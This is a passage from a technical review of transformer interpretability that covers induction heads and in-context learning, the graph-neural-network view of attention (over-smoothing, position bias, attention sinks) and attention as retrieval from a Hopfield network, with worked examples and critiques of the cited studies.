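Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They could not expand the equations of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. Heads can meet this definition through more than one mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson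 and colleagues saw signs of a second one, in which an earlier head passes along the position of the previous copy and the induction head attends to the next position.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, from small ones with one to six layers up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss) after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

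To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k'_s = \lambda\, k_s + (1-\lambda)\, k_{s-1}$$

where training sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer should now be enough. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before.

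They also ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations, all in the small models. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where heads and MLPs may interact. For the large models they had no ablations and only about 15 training snapshots, so the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there was correlational. They also noted a plausible confound, since the window may be when a model first learns to combine layers at all, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. Barez and colleagues add that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model depends on it now, but not whether the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

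For safety reasons, Olsson and colleagues also considered whether in-context learning involves mesa-optimization, meaning an optimization algorithm that the model has learned to run internally. They saw no evidence of it, but their causal results cover only small models, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

### Induction heads in recent research

Later work has narrowed the claim, starting with what counts as in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds of head hardly overlap, but their scores are correlated, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating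 induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with examples about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it greatly. On the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from measuring two different abilities.

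Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, and speculated that learning induction helps these heads develop their later function. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this link directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model and 93.5 percent for one trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

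On 34 tasks that require a model to produce the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the modified model did about as well as the normal one (19.5 against 20.6 percent). It did better when the answer never appeared among the examples (22.1 against 15.1 percent). It learned these tasks at about the same time as the normal model, but without the abrupt change. These results count against the idea that such abilities can develop only after the burst of induction heads, though the modified model still had some weaker induction heads and the main results come from one training run per condition.

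Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that copying also has two routes, with some heads copying whole words or concepts alongside the familiar ones that copy token by token. After they ablated 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When they ablated the concept heads instead, the model translated worse but copied nonsense as well as before.

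For tasks that do depend on repetition, the original account has held up well. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance after a similar ablation in a speech model. But other components matter too. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the MLP in the same layer hurt copying in small models at least as much as ablating the top induction head.

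How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with "grown" and "looped" ones. Grown models start shallow and duplicate their layers during training, while looped models apply the same layers repeatedly. In the main comparison, at about 3 billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary ones, both on prompts with examples and on predicting later tokens.

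### Applying the four tests

The path expansion holds for every attention-only network, including those with random weights, so by itself it fails the first two tests. The claim that a trained model contains induction heads passes both. *Reading Without a Reader* gives a chance score of about 0.011 for attention to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, while the best heads in eight small trained models scored between 0.869 and 0.978.

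The claim also led to new measurements on repeated random tokens and on one-layer models with smeared keys, and both came out as predicted. A more recent intervention fits it too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component, which should reduce the need for induction heads. On random sequences, these 1.7-billion-parameter models copied better than ordinary models of the same size and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

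It is less clear how much the equivalence contributed to this success. To find induction heads in a large model, researchers need only run it on a repeated random sequence and record where each head attends. The training method of Şahin and colleagues requires only the copying rule. Neither uses the expanded matrices. The smeared-key experiment relied more on the derivation. According to the equations, a second layer is needed because the keys must be shifted by one token, and the experiment altered that step.

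## Transformers as graph neural networks

The path expansion fails at the MLP, but another rewriting covers the whole decoder block, including the MLP and normalization. It treats tokens as the nodes of a graph and attention as the messages between them.

### Attention as message passing

A graph neural network computes a vector for every node of a graph, such as a molecule whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. Most of these networks use message passing, which Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, divides into three steps:

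1. For each node $t$ and each neighbor $s$, compute a message $m_{t,s} = \psi(x_t, x_s)$.
2. Combine the messages that arrive at $t$ with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum.
3. Compute the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message, $x'_t = \phi(x_t, m_t)$.

The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ are learned. To get a transformer, Joshi uses a complete graph, with every token connected to every token, including itself. The message from $s$ to $t$ is the weighted value $\alpha_{t,s} v_s$, the messages to $t$ are summed, and $\phi$ contains the residual connection, the normalization and the MLP. These steps give the transformer's equations.

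One detail needs care. A message should depend on only two nodes, but an attention weight depends on every token through the softmax denominator. The identity becomes exact if each message has two parts,

$$m_{t,s} = \left(w_{t,s}\, v_s,\; w_{t,s}\right), \qquad w_{t,s} = \exp\left(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_k}\right)$$

and $\phi$ divides the first sum by the second. In the three-token example, the messages to token 3 are (4.113, 0) with 4.113, (0, 0.486) with 0.243, and (1, 2) with 1. They add up to (5.113, 2.486) and 5.356, and the division gives the familiar output of (0.955, 0.464).

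Joshi's derivation has no causal mask. With the mask, the edges among three tokens are 1→2, 1→3 and 2→3, plus an edge from each token to itself. Without those self-edges, this is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path returns to its start.

On its own, this identity reveals little about any trained model. The graph is the same for every text of a given length and every setting of the weights. Training changes only the functions $\psi$ and $\phi$, which the graph view leaves almost unrestricted. Joshi's main conclusion is that transformers are graph networks "currently winning the hardware lottery", because current chips multiply dense matrices much faster than they pass messages along sparse edges. The connection also inspired graph transformers, which apply attention to all nodes and supply the edges only as hints, much as a language model gets hints about word order.

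The identity can still be useful if theorems about graph networks carry over to language models. Graph researchers had already studied how repeated message passing loses information.

### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, argues that this body of theory explains many failures of language models. Over-smoothing means that the nodes' vectors become more and more alike as layers mix them, the way dollops of paint blend into one color. A common measure is the Dirichlet energy, which compares each of $N$ nodes with its set of neighbors $\mathcal{N}_t$ and shrinks toward zero as they converge:

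$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{N}_t} \lVert x_t - x_s \rVert^2$$

According to Lee, graph networks rarely have more than six layers, partly for this reason. Language models have dozens.

Over-squashing means that a vector of fixed size has to hold information from too many nodes, so some of it gets lost. Researchers measure it by the derivative of one node's final vector with respect to another node's input. If the derivative is close to zero, changing the input barely affects the final vector. Lee also lists under-reaching, where a network has too few layers for information to get from one node to another. This rarely happens with full attention, because every earlier token is one step away.

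A small case shows both of the first two effects. Take three tokens and two layers of uniform causal attention, and leave out everything else. After the first layer, token 1 still has its own content, token 2 has half of each of the first two tokens, and token 3 has a third of each token. The second layer averages these mixtures, so token 3 ends with

$$\tfrac13\,(1,0,0) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right) + \tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac{11}{18},\ \tfrac{5}{18},\ \tfrac{2}{18}\right)$$

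The last token draws 11/18 of its content from token 1, 5/18 from token 2 and only 2/18 from itself, although no attention weight favored token 1. More layers make the imbalance worse:

| Layers | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.887 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

If the tokens start at 0, 6 and 12, they are at 0, 3 and 6 after one layer and 0, 1.5 and 3 after two. The gaps between them halve with each layer, which is over-smoothing.

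Counting paths reveals over-squashing. Token 1 can reach the final position through any of the three tokens in the middle layer, token 2 through two of them, and token 3 only through itself. With 100 tokens and six layers, the first token has about 92 million paths to the last position, and the last token has one. Over-squashing typically weakens the influence of distant nodes in a graph network, but under a causal mask it weakens the influence of the most recent tokens.

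The example exaggerates, because real blocks have residual connections. Suppose each layer takes half of a token's new vector from its old one and half from uniform attention. After two layers, the last token's shares are 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444, so it keeps four times as much of its own content as in the example. A well-known theorem on rank collapse also assumes no residual connections, and no MLPs, so its result need not hold for a full transformer. Under those assumptions, all the tokens' vectors converge to the same vector exponentially fast with depth, so the matrix that contains them approaches rank one.

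### Counting and copying

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, ask how much information the last token's final vector can retain, since the model predicts the next token from it. They first prove that if a sequence is copied with its last token repeated, the final vectors of the two versions become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. They call this representational collapse. Unlike rank collapse, it depends on the length of the context and can occur in networks with residual connections and MLPs.

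This happens because averaging dilutes each input. In a uniform average of 599 ones and a single zero, the zero lowers the result from 1 to about 0.9983. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, this rounds to exactly 1, so the model can't distinguish the input from one made up entirely of ones. Averaging also makes counting hard, because the average of five copies of a vector equals the average of fifty.

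Failures of Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, motivated the theory. Barbero and colleagues asked it for the last element of a string of ones that ended in a zero. Once the string reached a length of about 300, it started to answer "one". It did considerably better when the zero came first and the question was about the first element. A hint that the answer might not be one also helped, as did alternating ones and zeros. They also asked it to add up ones, count ones in two kinds of sequence and count how often a word appeared. Errors grew rapidly with length, and 100 was by far the most common answer, so the model was probably estimating instead of counting.

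To explain why the first element was easier to copy than the last, Barbero and colleagues derived a bound on over-squashing. The bound on the final vector's sensitivity to an input token is a sum over all paths between the two, each weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have many such paths. This bound is the part of the theory that comes from graph networks, and it fits failures the researchers had already seen. The proof of representational collapse relies only on softmax spreading a fixed total over more tokens as the input grows.

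The collapse theorem led to new measurements. In the open model Gemma 7B, the difference between the two final vectors approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits, and after more digits when they varied. The theorem also suggests breaking up long repetitions, and adding a comma after every third digit in a copying task kept the vectors well apart. This change is easy to make, but the researchers measured the vectors, not how accurately the model then copied.

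### Position bias

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, turned the pattern in the three-token table into a theorem. They studied attention-only networks with one head per layer and no residual connections. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s content that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$, which is an entry in the product of the attention matrices. Without positional encodings, and with bounded weight matrices, there are constants $C$ and $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that

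$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^{t} \quad \text{for every } j > 1$$

Every token's content therefore converges to that of the first token. This happens for any text and any network parameters, trained or untrained, because softmax gives every allowed connection a weight above zero.

The graph view helps most in generalizing this result. Wu and colleagues define a center node as one with paths to every other node. Under the causal mask, only the first token qualifies. It remains the only center node if each token can see only a short window of recent tokens, since its content can travel from window to window, and the theorem predicts the same convergence at a slower rate. If all tokens can see a prefix of several tokens, the content converges to the whole prefix. Both predictions agree with earlier experiments, which found heavy attention on the first token in models with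 sliding windows and on every prefix token in models with a prefix.

Positional encodings can counteract the bias. One type subtracts $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, so that every layer favors recent tokens. Across many layers this competes with the growing number of paths from early tokens, and the greatest influence comes from a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

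With $t = 10$ and $m = 0.1$, the peak is about 95 tokens back, and doubling the depth doubles that distance. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, have a similar but weaker effect.

To test these predictions, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the matching item among eight labeled ones. The correct item was equally likely to be in any position, so the training data had no position bias. Deeper networks favored earlier items more strongly with every type of encoding, and the distance penalty reduced this bias more than rotary encodings did. In a second experiment, the correct item always came first or last. A network with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned the bias toward the first position but not the last. This counts against an earlier hypothesis that the mask imitates a positional encoding.

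However, the architecture is only part of the explanation. Language models are often worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long text than from either end. The small networks reproduced this U-shaped pattern only when they had positional encodings and the training data favored both ends.

### Attention sinks

In many heads of a trained language model, one token with little meaning, called an attention sink, receives most of the attention. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a common explanation: softmax weights must sum to one, so a head's attention must go somewhere even when no key matches the query well.

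Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, asked why this would be useful, and proposed that sinks slow down the mixing of information between tokens. They started from a more detailed path bound. Let $C$ limit how much any layer can magnify a small change. For the effect of input token $s$ on token $t$ after $L$ layers, they obtained

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_t^{(L)}}{\partial x_s^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{s = k_0,\, k_1,\, \ldots,\, k_L = t}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell, k_{\ell-1}}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{a,b} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{a,b} + \frac{\delta_{ab}}{H}\right)$$

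where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise, and represents the residual connection. The derivation treats the attention weights as if they did not depend on the input.

With one head, two layers and uniform attention over three tokens, the path sum for the effect of token 2 on token 3 is 0.944. If tokens 2 and 3 instead put 0.9 of their attention on token 1 and split the rest evenly among the other tokens they can attend to, the sum falls to 0.108. The sum for token 1's effect on token 3 rises from 1.28 to 2.79, but this is harmless if token 1 is the same marker in every text.

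A sink can preserve differences between tokens only because of the residual stream, without which tokens that all copied the same first token would become identical. A head can leave a token nearly unchanged by attending to a sink whose value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues found this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to an apostrophe when that is the previous token and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker's value vector had the smallest norm of any in the example.

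Deeper models mix tokens over more layers, and longer contexts contain more tokens to mix. Barbero and colleagues therefore predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. To test the second prediction, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. The models trained with a context of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts had many more, at similar validation losses.

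For model size, they compared three models from the Llama 3.1 family. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, measured on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads that are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The paper's introduction describes the last figure, 78.29 percent, as almost 80 percent of the attention, but in Section 4.2 it is a share of heads. The share of attention could be higher or lower. If 78.29 percent of heads each give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, the token's average weight over all heads is at least about 0.63.

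Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. As the theory predicts, it affected the other tokens much more when they removed the opening marker. However, some of the extra spread could come from other damage that removing the marker does to the model. In small models they had trained with the marker always in first position, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first, so the position matters more than the marker.

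Both predictions held, but a bound on sensitivity limits an effect only from above, so it cannot show that models need sinks. The size trend also comes from three models, and the bound leaves out some effects of architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that sinks strengthened steadily as the width of each head increased from 8 to 128, and that head width was the architectural factor that affected them most.

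Other recent studies look at how sinks form. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the sink in Llama 2 appears at about layer 2, exactly where the norm of the first token's vector jumps. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that changes in the geometry of the tokens' vectors precede sinks by two or three layers, and that editing this geometry alters the sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies a circuit that produces them, but each of its components is missing from some other model that still has sinks, so there is no universal mechanism. A common purpose could still explain why different mechanisms lead to the same pattern.

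### A graph transformer that rarely forms sinks

If sinks are a defense against mixing on a graph, transformers that process actual graphs might be expected to form them too. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, tested this with GRIT, a leading graph transformer in which only attention moves information between nodes. A node counts as a sink if its average attention weight is above 0.3, and the sink rate is the largest fraction of heads that share one sink in the layer where sinks are most common. GRIT's sink rate was 0.090 on molecules with about 23 atoms, while small language models had rates between 0.95 and 1.00 on texts of 23 tokens.

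The trend with size was also reversed. When Bismuth trained GRIT on larger molecules, the rate fell from 0.238 to 0.045 as the average size rose from 56 to 245 atoms. Part of this reversal comes from the fixed threshold, since a weight of 0.3 is harder to reach when attention is divided among more nodes. But the most attended node received 16.1 times an equal share of attention on the larger graphs, compared with 7.4 times on the smaller ones.

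The graph's structure does not explain the absence of sinks. Bismuth proves that symmetry can prevent them, because a model that ignores the order of nodes must give equal attention to nodes it cannot tell apart, and models given rings of identical atoms did spread their attention equally. But a model can usually tell the atoms in a real molecule apart, and symmetry and distance together ruled out a sink in at most 5.1 percent of heads.

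The main cause was the scoring function. A dot product between query and key grows with the size of the key, so a node with a very large vector can receive almost all the attention. GRIT instead adds the query and key, adjusts the sum for each pair of nodes, and compresses and clips the result. When Bismuth replaced only this score with a dot product, the sink rate rose from 0.090 to 0.680. In this modified model, doubling one node's vector made that node a sink in up to 38.8 percent of heads, compared with at most 0.2 percent in the original GRIT.

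The swap also raised the model's error from 0.064 to 0.373, which could have caused the sinks. To check this, Bismuth removed the information about bonds and graph structure from both versions, which left them with almost the same error (0.542 and 0.543). The dot-product version still had a much higher sink rate, 0.532 compared with 0.214. Adding an extra node connected to every atom, the equivalent of an opening marker, barely changed GRIT's sink rate.

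In the graph view, GRIT and its dot-product version are both a complete graph on which each node averages messages with softmax weights. They differ only in the form of the score inside $\psi$, a difference that the kernel view of attention makes explicit. So the graph view, which suggested the over-mixing theory, leaves out the detail that mattered most for whether sinks formed.

This doesn't refute the theory. Bismuth tested only one architecture with this kind of score, on molecules and with ten layers. These networks showed little over-smoothing with or without sinks, so the experiment could not show whether sinks prevent it. But the dot-product versions formed sinks anyway, which makes it less likely that over-mixing is the only reason sinks arise. Those sinks also had little effect. Removing all attention to the most attended node hurt most dot-product models about as much as removing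 it from a random node, while it doubled the relative damage in GRIT. A high attention weight can therefore mean opposite things. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) makes the same point about vision transformers, where a sink may do nothing or may broadcast shared information, and only the value vectors can distinguish the two.

### Did graph-based tools need the equivalence?

Several interpretability tools draw a transformer as a graph. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the earliest two, attention rollout and attention flow. Attention rollout combines each layer's average attention matrix $W$ with the residual connection as $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. This calculation gave the shares of 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 above. Attention flow treats the same weights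 as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow from an output to each input. In the three-token case, the flows are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which need not sum to one because the method calculates each input's flow separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They ranked the input words by how much blanking out each one mattered, then compared that ranking with the attention scores. At the top layer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with the ranking, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. On a sentiment model, all three correlated weakly with another measure of importance, at 0.14 or below. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that the evaluation did not use benchmarks independent of the model or compare rollout and flow with other methods for scoring relevance.

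Both tools need only a diagram of which vectors feed into which. Any feed-forward network has one, so neither tool relies on graph neural networks. Abnar and Zuidema did warn that a causal mask would bias both tools toward the first tokens, five years before Wu and colleagues analyzed that bias.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also take into account what each token sends. They split the output of a block into the vectors $z_j$ that sum to it and score each by how close it comes to the total $y$:

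$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Dividing by the sum of all the proximities gives the importance of each vector. In the worked example from the first section, without the residual connection, token 3 gives itself an attention weight of 0.187, but its importance is 0.39 because its value vector is long. The method keeps connections above a threshold and traces them down from the prediction. On a batch of 50 prompts it took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes, and it recovered most of the heads in a known GPT-2 circuit.

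In Llama 2, Ferrando and Voita found that heads attending to the previous token were among the most important in their layers. They also found that the first period in a text often acts like the opening marker, even in "St. Thomas", where it doesn't end a sentence. Their method splits attention into separate contributions, as in the path expansion, and again does not use the equivalence with graph networks.

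Two other methods do start from that equivalence, and both deal with data that are already graphs. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SLASH the Sink*, gave language models graphs as lists of edges. Some heads in the middle layers attended to earlier edges from the same node, as a graph network would, but most of their attention went to the sink. If the sink's weight is $\lambda$ for two tokens, it shrinks the distance between their outputs by a factor of $1-\lambda$. The researchers multiplied the sink's weight by a factor $\gamma$ and gave the freed attention to the other tokens, which enlarges the distance by

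$$\frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this is a factor of 3. The change improved results on graph problems and molecular prediction without any training. Here the sink makes tokens more alike, whereas Barbero and colleagues see it as keeping them distinct. The accounts differ because Liu and colleagues analyze the output of attention before it is added to the residual stream. Earlier methods had reduced sinks in ordinary text without retraining, so the graph view mainly contributed a way to choose which heads to change.

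In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) combine attention matrices across heads and layers into one graph of information flow. They apply this method to graph transformers, where they can compare the resulting graph with the input graph. When attention could connect any pair of nodes, the two graphs tended not to match, and models with different patterns of information flow performed similarly.

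## Attention as retrieval from a Hopfield network

In the graph view, a head that attends to one token and a head that averages over hundreds both pass messages on the same complete graph. Another rewriting of attention starts from the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. This rewriting treats the keys as memories and the query as a cue, and it gives a condition for when repeated attention retrieves one memory and when it blends several.

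### Energy and capacity

An associative memory looks up an item by its content, so part of a pattern is enough to recover the rest. In the classical network, each stored pattern $x_i$ is a list of $d$ entries, each 1 or −1, and the network's current state $q$ is another such list. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, write its energy as

$$E(q) = -\tfrac12\sum_i \left(x_i^\top q\right)^2 = -\tfrac12\, q^\top W q, \qquad W = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

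The energy is low when the state $q$ closely resembles a stored pattern. An update replaces each entry of $q$ with the sign of the matching entry of $Wq$, and repeated updates lower the energy until the state stops changing.

Suppose the network stores only (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), where the last entry is wrong. The dot product of the two is 2, so the energy is −2. $Wq$ is twice the stored pattern, so taking the sign of each entry recovers that pattern and lowers the energy to −8. The opposite pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also a minimum with an energy of −8, and it is called a spurious state because it was never stored.

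Stored patterns also interfere with one another. A classical network can hold only about $0.138d$ random patterns, even if small errors are allowed. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) raised this limit by replacing the square in the energy with a higher power $n$, which makes the capacity grow like $d^{\,n-1}$. A higher power increases the matching pattern's contribution to the energy relative to the others. For example, with $d = 64$, a state that equals one stored pattern has a dot product of 64 with that pattern and typically about 8 in magnitude with another random pattern. The ratio of their squares is 64, and the ratio of their fourth powers is 4,096.

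Demircigil and colleagues (2017) replaced the power with an exponential and obtained a capacity of $2^{d/2}$. For $d = 64$ that is about 4.3 billion patterns, compared with about 9 for the classical network. At that limit the patterns are stable, but the network can no longer repair damaged copies of them.

### The update that equals attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version to continuous vectors so that it could serve as a layer in a neural network. Leaving out constants, their energy for a state $\xi$ is

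$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i \exp\left(\beta\, x_i^\top \xi\right) + \tfrac12\,\xi^\top\xi$$

The first term rewards similarity to the stored patterns, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the most similar pattern dominates. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, x_i^\top\xi)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, x_j^\top\xi)}$$

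A gradient descent step of size 1 subtracts this from $\xi$ and leaves

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Ramsauer and colleagues derive the same update in a way that guarantees the energy never rises. The first term of the energy is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at the current state. Replacing it with the tangent leaves a quadratic whose minimum is at this weighted average.

If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, then the $p_i$ are the attention weights for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

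Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns this network can store grows exponentially with the dimension. But their formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in their 20-dimensional example and about 11 in their 75-dimensional one, so the growth rate alone doesn't show how many patterns a real attention head can store. The link to biological memory is even looser. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classes it as a functional analogy, because the equations don't come from a specific biological mechanism.

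### Retrieval and averaging

Take the stored patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query (0.8, 0.2). The dot products are 0.8 and 0.2. At $\beta = 1$, the softmax gives weights of 0.646 and 0.354, which are also the coordinates of the new state. Feeding that state back in makes the weights more equal, and the state drifts to the average, (0.5, 0.5). At $\beta = 8$, the first update gives 0.992 and 0.008, and the state stays near the first pattern. The table shows the weight on the first pattern:

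| $\beta$ | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.858 | 0.896 | 0.915 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

The energy explains the difference. At $\beta = 1$, it is lower at the average (−0.943) than at the first pattern (−0.813), so the state settles at the average. At $\beta = 8$, it is lower at the pattern (−0.500) than at the average (−0.337). Even then the state never reaches (1, 0) exactly, because softmax gives every pattern some weight. Santos and colleagues name this inexact retrieval as a drawback of the continuous network and propose replacements for softmax that can retrieve a pattern exactly.

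The switch happens at $\beta = 2$. If the two coordinates differ by $\delta$, one update changes the difference to $\tanh(\beta\delta/2)$, so repeated updates shrink it toward zero when $\beta$ is at most 2. Alswaidan and Varner (2026) generalize this condition in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*. The energy has a single minimum whenever $\beta\sigma^2 < 2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of stored patterns (1 in this example).

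A transformer fixes $\beta$ at $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, but training can still sharpen the attention weights by increasing the norms of the queries and keys. The equivalence with a Hopfield network therefore holds both for a head that looks up one token and for a head that averages them all. Describing attention as memory retrieval doesn't distinguish between these cases, so finding out which one applies to a trained head requires measuring that head.

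### What the identity leaves out

Santos and colleagues note that the update matches an attention layer with a single head and identity projection matrices. A real layer differs in several ways:

- A Hopfield network repeats its update with the same patterns until the state settles. An attention layer updates once, and the next layer computes new keys with new weights. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update comes very close to the fixed point if the matching pattern is well separated from the others. That covers $\beta = 8$ in the table but not $\beta = 1$.
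- The Hopfield update returns an average of keys, while a head returns an average of values. In the three-token example from the first section, the average of the keys for token 3 is (0.723, 0.232), but the head outputs (0.955, 0.464). Ramsauer and colleagues bridge the gap by multiplying the keys by a further matrix, which can't work if two tokens have the same key and different values.
- A layer has many heads, each with its own energy, and a step that lowers one energy may raise another.
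- The residual connection adds the result to the old state instead of replacing it. At $\beta = 8$, the query (0.8, 0.2) would move to (1.792, 0.208), not to (0.992, 0.008).
- The causal mask gives every token a different set of memories, so the tokens of a text don't descend one shared energy.

Alswaidan and Varner write that every attention head implicitly minimizes the Hopfield energy, but their derivation sets the values equal to the keys.

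Two more recent derivations include several of the missing parts. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, give each token $t$ its own energy, which depends only on the tokens up to $t$ and adds up all the heads:

$$\epsilon_t(x) = -\tau\sum_h \log\sum_{s\le t}\exp\left(\frac{x^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h\, x_s}{\tau}\right)$$

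One gradient step of size 1, starting from $x = x_t$ and with $\tau = \sqrt{d_k}$, gives

$$x'_t = x_t + \sum_h (W_Q^h)^\top \sum_{s\le t}\alpha^h_{t,s}\, k^h_s$$

This is masked multi-head attention with a residual connection, except that the keys also serve as the values and the transposed query matrix serves as the output matrix. Rotary position encodings complicate the derivation, so Xu and colleagues use another kind of position encoding.

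Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, start from the Helmholtz free energy of physics and treat tokens as particles that pull on one another. For their result to be exact, the token's vector and the transformed vectors of the others must all have the same length. If the lengths only stay below some bound, attention lowers an upper bound on the free energy instead. Ren and colleagues also need a tie between the matrices, and in both accounts it amounts to

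$$W_O W_V = c\, W_Q^\top W_K$$

for each head, with some constant $c$. They acknowledge that practical layers don't restrict the value matrix in this way, and suggest that the extra freedom may allow a better path.

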